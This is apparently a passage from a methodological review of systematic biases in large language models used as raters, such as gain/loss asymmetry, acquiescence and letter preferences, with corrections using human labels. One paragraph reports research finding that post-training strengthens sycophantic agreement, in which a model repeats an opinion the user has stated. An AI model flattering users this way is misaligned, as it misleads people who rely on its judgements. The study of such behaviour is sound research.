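In eight of the nine models, $\beta$ was larger for gains than for losses, by between 1.2 and 24.3 points. The gap was largest in Gemini 3 Flash, which rated wins of £6 or more at about 50 and losses of the same size at about -26. The ninth model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated small losses as more intense than small gains, but above about £2 it rated gains as more intense. People who do this task rate gains and losses as about equally intense.

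The asymmetry depended heavily on how the researchers asked for ratings. Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all 40 outcomes in a single prompt, and those ratings rose almost in proportion to the money. GPT-5 nano's asymmetry disappeared, and Kimi's went from 3.1 points in favour of gains to 1.4 points in favour of losses. In a second experiment, about changes in stock prices, rating the outcomes together removed the asymmetry in both models. The asymmetry was also largely absent when models chose between a gamble and a sure sum, which always involves a comparison.

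The format may explain part of this, because the joint prompt required a numbered list of answers, which may encourage a model to spread out its ratings. Marks and Vollberg therefore also had the two models rate outcomes one at a time while able to see the ratings they had already given. The results lay in between. In the first experiment, Kimi's asymmetry was no longer significant, while GPT-5 nano still rated small gains as more intense than small losses.

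The base model was Llama 3.1 405B. Its fitted ratings averaged 41 for a £5 gain and -32 for a £5 loss, and the gap remained after the researchers removed faulty answers. They call this result preliminary. It comes from an earlier round of tests whose prompts did not state the odds, and the provider withdrew the model before the researchers could retest it. They also had no post-trained version of the model for comparison. The result is evidence that the asymmetry can exist without post-training, but not that post-training leaves it unchanged.

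On this scale, favouring gains is also indistinguishable from favouring high numbers. If a model rates a gain $g$ and an equal loss $-l$, the average of the two ratings is

$$\frac{g-l}{2}$$

which would be zero if they were equally intense. For the base model and £5 it is +4.5, or 4.5% of the length of the scale. For Gemini 3 Flash and large sums it is about +12. A model that shifted every rating upwards by that amount would seem to care more about gains even if it didn't. Reversing the scale, so that 50 meant "very unhappy", would separate the two explanations. A habit of giving high numbers would then make losses look more intense, while a real lean towards the positive would still favour gains.

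Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models may have learned the asymmetry from human language. *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (Dodds et al., 2015) found that people use positive words more than negative ones across languages and kinds of text. A model trained on such text might associate good news with strong words, even though bad events usually affect people more than good ones do.

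If this explanation also applies to ratings of texts, a model should over-rate the sentiment of ambiguous texts more than that of clear ones, because an ambiguous text gives it little to go on besides its expectation. But annotators grew up with the same language and may have the same expectation, in which case the model's scores would match theirs and show no error. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the results for the French product reviews, which large models misclassified as negative far more often than as positive.

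### Agreement and the letter B

If models had learned people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, they might answer yes when asked whether a comment is toxic, and perhaps give high ratings too.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models by rewording questions about legal texts. A neutral version might ask whether a clause is "valid" or "void", while other versions might ask "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" A model accepts the statement that the clause is valid by answering "valid", "yes" and "no" respectively, and a consistent model would accept it equally often under all three wordings. The table shows how often each model accepted the statement, out of 3,394 English questions.

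| Model | Neutral question | "Do you agree?", answered "yes" | "Do you disagree?", answered "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,915 | 2,279 | 1,390 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,704 | 1,416 | 734 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,985 | 2,557 | 1,605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,768 | 1,289 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,417 | 1,476 |

Every model accepted the statement less often when the question mentioned agreeing or disagreeing, which is the opposite of the human tendency. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no", whatever it means. His counts don't support that for the third question, where "no" means accepting the statement. He compares the "no" answers there with the neutral answers that rejected the statement. Compared with the neutral answers that accepted it, all five models answered "no" less often. A tendency to reject the statement fits the counts better, though the double negative may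 also have caused errors. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

A model's bias in yes-or-no answers may not appear when it rates on a scale. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, five models answered as simulated survey respondents and judged the sentiment of 213 news headlines. When they rated the headlines from 1 to 6, they judged about 40% positive, and their ratings showed no consistent error compared with people's. When the same models had to answer with one of two letters, they judged only 25% positive. The researchers alternated which letter meant "positive", so a preference for one letter can't explain the drop.

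Models do have a slight tendency to agree with statements on questionnaires with numerical scales. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models use the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees to fill in a questionnaire about work as each person would. Across statements in favour of change and complaints about it, the models agreed more than people did, by 0.24 of the standard deviation between people, and 29 of the 37 models showed a difference in this direction.

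But the models' average answer over the whole questionnaire was 0.49 points lower than people's, on mostly five-point scales, whereas a general tendency to give high numbers would have raised it. The models also used the middle of the scale more and the ends less. This evidence is indirect because the models were describing an employee rather than rating a text. The employees may also have flattered themselves, while the prompt told the models not to.

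Post-training may weaken a model's tendency to agree. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared Llama 2 base models with their preference-trained versions. When the wording invited agreement, the base models changed their answers more than the preference-trained versions did.

An experiment with another Llama 2 model shows most clearly why it is risky to infer an attitude from a model's answers. In *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) asked the model whether extracts from film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". Half the extracts were positive. The model got all of those right but only 15% of the negative ones, so it called about 92% of the extracts positive, which looked like a strong positive bias.

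The researchers then swapped the labels, and the model started to favour "(B) Negative". To test whether it preferred whichever option came last, they put (B) first, and it still favoured (B). Finally, they replaced the letters with "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative". The model now got 75% of the positive extracts and 96% of the negative ones right, so it called about 40% of the extracts positive. Changing the two letters had moved the apparent error from +42 percentage points to -10. The remaining lean towards the negative could also be a preference for a letter or a position. The model is small and old, but the check is easy to run and works for any model.

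### What the signs of the errors imply

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's observation that each model errs in the same direction on sentiment and toxicity is useful here. Let $n$ be a model's habit of giving high numbers, $k$ its kindness and $c$ its caution, each measured by how far it shifts the average rating. If each habit shifts every scale by the same amount, the mean errors are

$$\bar e_{\text{sentiment}} = n + k, \qquad \bar e_{\text{toxicity}} = n - k + c, \qquad \bar e_{\text{civility}} = n + k - c$$

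If caution plays no part, the product of the first two errors is $n^2 - k^2$, where $n$ is the effect of a number habit and $k$ is the effect of kindness. This product is positive only if $n$ is larger in size than $k$, so if a model errs in the same direction on both ratings, the number habit must affect its ratings more than kindness does.

With caution included, the sentiment and toxicity ratings are no longer enough to identify what causes the errors. A model with errors of +0.1 on sentiment and +0.2 on toxicity could have a number habit of 0.15 and a slight harshness of 0.05, or it could have kindness of 0.1, caution of 0.3 and no number habit. A civility rating would distinguish the two explanations, because the first predicts a civility error of +0.1 and the second predicts -0.2.

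Models that under-rate both sentiment and toxicity are harder to explain without a general tendency to give low numbers, which accounts for both errors. Politeness and safety training would not be expected to make a model rate text as both more negative and less toxic than it is.

A habit of favouring certain numbers therefore fits the shared direction of the errors better than politeness does. This is an inference from the signs of average errors, and those signs are uncertain for models whose errors are close to zero. The habit would also have to differ between models, with some favouring high numbers and others low ones. It isn't needed to explain the largest errors on toxicity, which came from scales centred on zero.

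Differences between models also suggest that post-training does not push them all the same way. Zephyr and Mistral are both post-trained, but in Kotte's tests Zephyr missed many hateful tweets while Mistral wrongly flagged harmless ones. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on judgements about social situations. Post-training made Llama and Qwen more likely to put personal preferences before cultural norms, and made DeepSeek and Mistral less likely to.

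Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, offer a way to look for number habits directly. They had ten post-trained models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as valence (pleasantness), arousal and morality, with five ratings of each word per model. They split the rating that model $j$ gave word $i$ on its $k$th try into parts:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

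Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\tau_i$ is the effect of the word shared across models, $\beta_j$ is the model's constant offset, $\iota_{ij}$ is the effect specific to that model and word, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is chance variation. A model that tends to give high numbers would have a positive $\beta_j$ on every quality.

The offsets explained a substantial part of the variation in morality ratings, while the models mostly agreed on valence. A single rating habit should affect all the qualities about equally, so this difference is slight evidence against one. The size of the offsets doesn't show whether the same models rated high each time, but comparing each model's offsets across the 14 qualities would. The arousal ratings would be especially helpful because the prompt put "excited" at 1 and "calm" at 9, so a model that favours high numbers should rate words as too calm.

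This method can't detect a tendency that all ten models share, because a shared tendency would become part of $\mu$. Researchers need human ratings on the same scale to detect one.

### Before and after post-training

The most direct test would have a base model and its post-trained version rate the same texts on the same scale. The human reference scores cancel out of the comparison:

$$\bar e_{\text{after}} - \bar e_{\text{before}} = \bar m_{\text{after}} - \bar m_{\text{before}}$$

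Researchers could therefore measure how far post-training moves the ratings without recruiting annotators, but would need them to learn whether the ratings moved closer to people's.

If the base model over-rated by as much as the assistant, post-training would not be needed to explain the error. If the error appeared only after post-training, then post-training would be responsible, and comparing the direction of the change with the table of predictions would help identify which part of it. To isolate the effect of caution, researchers could compare two assistants built from the same base model, one trained only to be helpful and the other trained to be harmless as well. Bai and colleagues trained both kinds for other purposes. If only the second gave higher toxicity ratings, harmlessness training would be the cause.

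Base models are hard to compare with post-trained ones because they don't reliably follow instructions. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how models describe abstract concepts, more than half of the base models' answers to the original prompt were unusable. The researchers had to add examples, which influenced the answers. Examples that emphasised one kind of description raised its share by 6 to 8 percentage points in base models and by 3 to 4 points in post-trained ones. In a rating task, examples with high scores might likewise raise a base model's ratings more than a post-trained model's, and so hide or create a difference between them.

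*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares models at several stages of training on ratings of emotional situations. To get a rating from the base model, the researchers end the prompt just where the number should come and take the number to which the model gives the highest probability. The model doesn't have to follow an instruction, and it needs no examples.

The closest published comparisons concern judgements other than sentiment and toxicity. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. One task was to say whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models did not do so in their own answers, and post-training made those answers worse on average, lowering $d'$ by 0.34. Another task was to judge whether statements,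 including negated ones, were true. Several base models answered poorly although their internal states contained the right answer, and post-training corrected this.

In both tasks, post-training mainly changed how the models used the information they had encoded about a text to produce an answer, and its effect on judgement varied. A small amount of training data could also determine the direction of the change. After Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data, the model got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages but gave reversed answers on chat messages. If ratings behave in the same way, a few thousand rated texts in one company's training data might be enough to make its model rate some kinds of text too high and others too low.

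Post-training can also strengthen a tendency the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the parts of a model that make it repeat an opinion the user has stated. These parts already worked in the base model, but after post-training the ten strongest had more than twice the effect. Rating a text is a different task, since the prompt normally contains no opinion to agree with. But testing ratings before and after post-training could show the same pattern, with a small positive lean in the base model and a larger one in the assistant.

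Laubrock's method would also help to distinguish errors in reading the text from a tendency to choose certain numbers. Researchers could train a simple program to predict human toxicity ratings from a model's internal states, then apply it to new texts. If the program's predictions were accurate while the model's own ratings were too high, the internal states would have contained the right information about toxicity, and the error would have arisen when the model turned it into a number.

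## Correcting skewed ratings with human labels

Researchers can correct skew in a model's ratings without knowing its cause if people label some of the same texts. Comparing the human labels with the model's ratings shows how far off the model is on average. Researchers can then adjust its other ratings or, more safely, the totals they calculate from them.

### Why more model ratings don't help

Suppose a model overrates the toxicity of comments by 0.3 points on average, and its scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If researchers use its scores for 100 comments to estimate the average toxicity of a large collection, the standard error is 0.15 points, and their 95% confidence interval will contain the true average only about half the time. With 10,000 comments, the standard error falls to 0.015 points, but the interval is still centred 0.3 points too high, so it almost never contains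 the true average. Asking the model to rate each comment several times doesn't remove this bias either.

Mehrotra and colleagues found this problem in all eight models they tested. They used three kinds of prompt and calculated 95% intervals from model ratings alone. No combination of model, prompt and task produced intervals that contained the human average more than 73% of the time. The median rate was 45% for politeness and 9% for offensiveness.

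Comparing a model's ratings with human scores for a random sample of comments gives a direct estimate of the model's mean error. If its errors on single comments have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a sample of 200 comments gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.06 points.

### Correcting a share

For labels such as "hateful", the correction reverses the formula for the share a model reports. If $\hat p$ is the observed share, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $m$ the missed-case rate, the true share is

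$$p = \frac{\hat p - f}{1 - m - f}$$

In the hate-speech test by Kotte described earlier, Mistral labelled 75.2% of the tweets hateful, with a false-alarm rate of 60.4% and a missed-case rate of 5.1%. The formula gives

$$p = \frac{0.752 - 0.604}{1 - 0.051 - 0.604} = \frac{0.148}{0.345} \approx 0.43$$

which is the share that the annotators found. This success is built in. The error rates come from the same 500 tweets as the observed share, so the formula only undoes the arithmetic that produced it.

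Researchers estimate the error rates from a small sample and apply them to a much larger collection. Suppose they hand-label 100 tweets, of which 43 are hateful. They estimate the missed-case rate from those 43 tweets and the false-alarm rate from the other 57. The correction divides by 0.345, which nearly triples any error in the numerator, and the corrected share has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Counting the hateful tweets in the sample, without using the model, would give a standard error of 5 points.

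Another formula makes better use of a random sample from the same collection. Let $v$ be the share of flagged tweets that people call hateful, and $w$ the share of unflagged tweets that they call hateful. Then

$$p = \hat p\,v + (1-\hat p)\,w$$

For Mistral, $v$ is 0.54 and $w$ is 0.09, which again gives 0.43. With 100 labelled tweets, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so a model this inaccurate improves little on a simple count.

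The first formula is useful mainly when the labelled texts come from a different collection, because $v$ and $w$ change with the share of hateful texts while $f$ and $m$ may stay the same. If $f$ or $m$ also changes, the formula can give a wrong share. Suppose 10% of the tweets in a new collection are hateful, and Mistral's false-alarm rate there is 50% instead of 60.4%. Mistral would flag about 54% of the tweets, and the formula with the old rates would return a share of -17%. This error would be easy to notice because a share can't be negative, but a smaller change in the error rates would give a plausible wrong answer.

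### Correcting numerical scores

The simplest way to correct scores is to subtract the mean error from each one. This works if the model is off by about the same amount on every text, but not if a few large over-ratings cause the mean error.

It also fails if the error depends on the score. Take the earlier example of a model that pulls scores on a 1–7 scale towards the middle, so that texts people rate 1 get 1.3 and texts they rate 7 get 6.7. Subtracting 0.3 corrects the 1.3 but lowers the 6.7 to 6.4, which doubles the error at the top. A straight line fitted to the human scores would fix both ends:

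$$\text{corrected score} = 4 + \frac{m-4}{0.9}$$

where $m$ is now the model's score. Real scores are noisier, and noise makes the best-fitting line flatter, so it moves every score towards the average of the labelled sample. If that sample was mostly harmless, the line will give scores that are too low in a more toxic collection.

A monotone curve is more flexible because it can bend anywhere, as long as a higher model score never gets a lower corrected score. This suits a model that gives most texts one of a few scores, but the curve needs more labels because each part of it depends on the texts with scores in that range. If 8% of comments are toxic, a random sample of 200 contains about 16 toxic ones, which is very few for estimating the upper half of the curve.

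A correction based only on the model's score, whether a line or a curve, cannot separate two texts with the same score. If a model gives 0 on a centred scale to both harmless and doubtful comments, the correction will treat them alike. Choosing a suitable scale beforehand avoids this. These corrections also cannot change the order in which the model ranks texts.

A single correction also can't fit groups of annotators whose averages differ, as those of Black and White annotators did in POPQUORN.

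Corrections don't carry over reliably to a new model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that switching models while keeping the same prompt and scale changed the mean error by up to 0.39 points for sentiment and 0.53 for toxicity. For toxicity, changing only the prompt moved the mean error by up to 0.71 points, and changing only the scale moved it by up to 0.93. If researchers replaced a model whose mean error was +0.2 with one whose mean error was -0.2, and kept subtracting 0.2 from the ratings, the corrected ratings would have a mean error of -0.4.

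There is a limit to how closely corrected scores should match the human ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, argue that some errors come from ambiguity in the task, and that pushing agreement past that point means fitting noise in the labels. They had two graduate students repeat part of four educational labelling tasks, and used the students' error rate $h$ and the model's error rate $g$ to estimate the part of the model's errors due to the task:

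$$\frac{h}{h+g}\times g$$

The part due to the task differed by less than 1% between GPT-3.5 and the much stronger GPT-5, but some of that stability follows from the formula itself. If people err on 20% of texts and the model's error rate falls from 50% to 30%, the part due to the task falls only from 14% to 12%, whatever the real reason for the improvement. The general point is still plausible, since a second group of annotators wouldn't reproduce the first group's labels exactly.

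### Prediction-powered inference

Often researchers need only an average for the whole collection. Prediction-powered inference, which Mehrotra and colleagues credit to work by Angelopoulos and others in 2023, corrects the average and leaves the single scores alone. The model first rates all $N$ texts. People then rate a random sample of $n$ texts, and the researchers add the average difference between the human and model scores in the sample to the model's overall average:

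$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - m_j)$$

Suppose the model's ratings average 2.6 over 10,000 comments. On a sample of 200 of those comments, the model averages 2.5 and people average 2.1. The correction is therefore -0.4, and the corrected estimate for the whole collection is 2.2. This is slightly higher than the human average of 2.1 because, judging by the model's scores, the sample appears slightly milder than the whole collection.

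The last step is a confidence interval. If the collection is large, the standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the model's errors and $\sigma_m$ that of its scores. With errors of 0.8 and scores of 1.5, this comes to 0.06 points. If human scores also have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 200 human labels alone would give 0.11, and researchers would need about 660 of them to match the combined estimate. A constant lean does no harm, however large it is, because it drops out of $\sigma_e$. What matters is how much the error varies from text to text.

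A later version, which Mehrotra and colleagues use, puts a weight $\lambda$ on the model's contribution:

$$\hat\theta = \bar h_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar m_{\text{all}} - \bar m_{\text{sample}})$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the formula above, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is the plain human average. Researchers choose the weight that gives the narrowest interval, so a model whose scores correlate weakly with the human ones gets a weight near zero.

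Skewed errors are still a problem in small samples. If a model is right on nine comments in ten and 3 points too high on the tenth, a sample of 20 comments has a 12% chance of containing no bad scores. The estimated correction would then be zero, and the interval would not reflect the error.

### More human labels where the model errs most

A random sample contains few ratings from small groups, so the averages for those groups remain uncertain. *Perspective-driven inference*, a March 2026 variant by Mehrotra and colleagues, collects more human labels from the groups whose ratings the model predicts least accurately. In their tests, the researchers had a budget for 200 of 1,000 human ratings and chose the first 100 at random. They then trained a program to predict the size of the model's error from the annotator's age, gender and other characteristics. They drew the remaining ratings in three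 batches, with a higher chance of selection where the predicted error was larger. To correct for this uneven selection, they weighted each rating in inverse proportion to its chance of being selected.

Annotators over 50 were the hardest group for GPT-5.2. The table shows coverage (how often, in 20 repetitions, a 95% interval contained that group's average) and the average error in percentage points.

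| Method, for annotators over 50 | Politeness: coverage | Politeness: error | Offensiveness: coverage | Offensiveness: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone, three prompts | 75–90% | 11.5–16.3 | 15–35% | 24.5–28.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, random sample | 85% | 13.6 | 90% | 5.6 |
| Variant with targeted sampling | 95% | 11.2 | 95% | 5.2 |

Human labels greatly improved the offensiveness estimates, but random sampling achieved nearly all of that improvement. The variant's coverage was better by one repetition in 20 for offensiveness and two in 20 for politeness, which could easily be chance. Its politeness estimates were hardly more accurate than GPT-5.2's best, because they used an average of only 12 human ratings from people over 50. The better coverage for politeness must therefore come mostly from wider intervals.

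Targeting one group leaves fewer labels for the others. Averaged over the three age groups, random sampling had a smaller error than the targeted variant on both tasks, at 6.4 against 7.1 points for politeness and 3.9 against 6.0 for offensiveness. Mehrotra and colleagues accept this tradeoff and recommend the variant for studies where accuracy on the hardest groups matters most. It doesn't help when a model's errors are similar across groups, which researchers can check with the first random batch before deciding whether to use it.

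### Averaging several models

Averaging the scores of several models can reduce the error without human labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the scores of three different models, whose prompts and scales could also differ. The size of the mean error was 37% lower than with a single model for sentiment and 35% lower for toxicity. Adding a fourth or fifth model helped little.

This is close to what one would expect if the models' leans were independent and centred on zero, in which case averaging three would cut the typical error by $1 - 1/\sqrt{3}$, or 42%. But the leans may have a common part. If $s$ is the lean that $K$ models share and $d_k$ is what is peculiar to model $k$, the error of their average is

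$$s + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k$$

Adding models shrinks the second term but does not change $s$. When the three models had to use the same prompt and scale, the reduction was only 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity. This is partly because the scale from -3 to 3 has a mean error of +0.31 points on toxicity, which stays the same when averaging three models that all use that scale.

Essay scoring is a harder case, because all three general models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested scored essays too low. The average of their scores would be 0.84 levels too low, compared with 0.54 for the best model alone.

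Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that their ratings are right. On toxicity, Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judge designs had an alpha of 0.96 with one another but only 0.91 to 0.94 with the human averages, depending on the prompt. Some of that gap is noise in the human ratings, but some may be error that the models share, and measuring that error requires human labels.

### Effects on research conclusions

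A constant lean in numerical scores cancels out when researchers compare two groups of texts. Errors in labels don't cancel so neatly. If a model's error rates are the same for both groups, the difference it reports is

$$\hat p_1 - \hat p_2 = (1-m-f)(p_1-p_2)$$

With Mistral's error rates on hate speech, a true difference of 10 percentage points between two groups would shrink to 3.5, and a study could easily miss it. If the error rates differ between groups, the model's ratings can show a difference where none exists. Suppose 40% of the texts in both groups are hateful, but the false-alarm rate is 5 points higher in one group because its texts contain more swear words. The measured share of hateful texts will then be 3 points higher in that group.

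In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from social science, including politeness, hate speech and political ideology, and wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on human labels and on labels from 18 models, and checked whether the results agreed on whether the groups differed significantly and in which direction.

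Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and those from the smallest models 50%. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they didn't. Random labels led to the wrong conclusion 53% of the time. GPT-4o reported a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. More accurate labels led to fewer wrong conclusions, but on one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

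Some of these errors are close calls, because Baumann and colleagues count it as an error if the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, although the two results are nearly the same. Error rates were highest near the 0.05 threshold, approaching 70%, but remained substantial far from it. The models tested were from the GPT-4o generation, so current ones may do better.

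The researchers then tested ways of adding human labels. Uncorrected model labels led to false discoveries 30% to 38% of the time, even when mixed with some human labels. Using 100 human labels alone lowered that rate to about 10%. Correction methods related to prediction-powered inference also lowered it, in one case to the intended 5%, but they missed far more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels alone cut the overall rate of wrong conclusions to about 20%, the best average result of any method they tried.

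In theory, a correction that gives the model the right weight should do at least as well as human labels alone in a large sample. It may have done worse here because researchers have to estimate the weight from the same few labels. The design also favoured human labels, because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as free of error. Any sample of those labels therefore matched the standard perfectly. For toxicity or sentiment, where one person's label is a noisy measure of the average, 100 human labels would be less informative.

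Researchers can also get false positives by choosing a model or prompt after seeing the results. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one tested combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers fix these choices in advance and report every combination they try.

### When annotators see the model's labels first

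One seemingly easy way to collect human labels is to have people check a model's labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when annotators see the model's suggestions before they decide. The study had 350 annotators according to the published abstract and 410 according to the preprint.

In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes from community discussions in New York about health and COVID vaccines, choosing from 20 themes. One group saw only the quotes. Other groups also saw GPT-4's suggested themes, shown as plain text, text marked as coming from AI, or answers already highlighted. A theme counted if at least three of the five chose it.

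Without suggestions, the themes chosen by the majority of people overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. With suggestions, the overlap was 81% to 87%. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. GPT-4's apparent F1 score was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as plain text, even though its own labels were the same in both comparisons. The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the discussions, as the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data went from 4 quotes to 19. People felt more confident with suggestions but didn't work faster.

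The assisted labels aren't necessarily worse, since some good suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked. But the labels are no longer an independent check on the model. Agreement among the annotators isn't an independent check either, because they had all seen the same suggestions. The overlap measure that requires all five people to agree rose from 8% to 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted.

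Schroeder and colleagues studied themes, and the pull of a suggested number on a toxicity scale could be stronger or weaker. If it exists, it would weaken every correction described here. Suppose people move a fraction $a$ of the way from their own rating to the model's. A true mean error of $\bar e$ would then look like

$$(1-a)\,\bar e$$

If $a$ is 0.6, a model that over-rates by 0.5 points appears to over-rate by only 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 would leave its scores 0.3 points too high, and a second check with the same kind of assisted labels would again understate the error.
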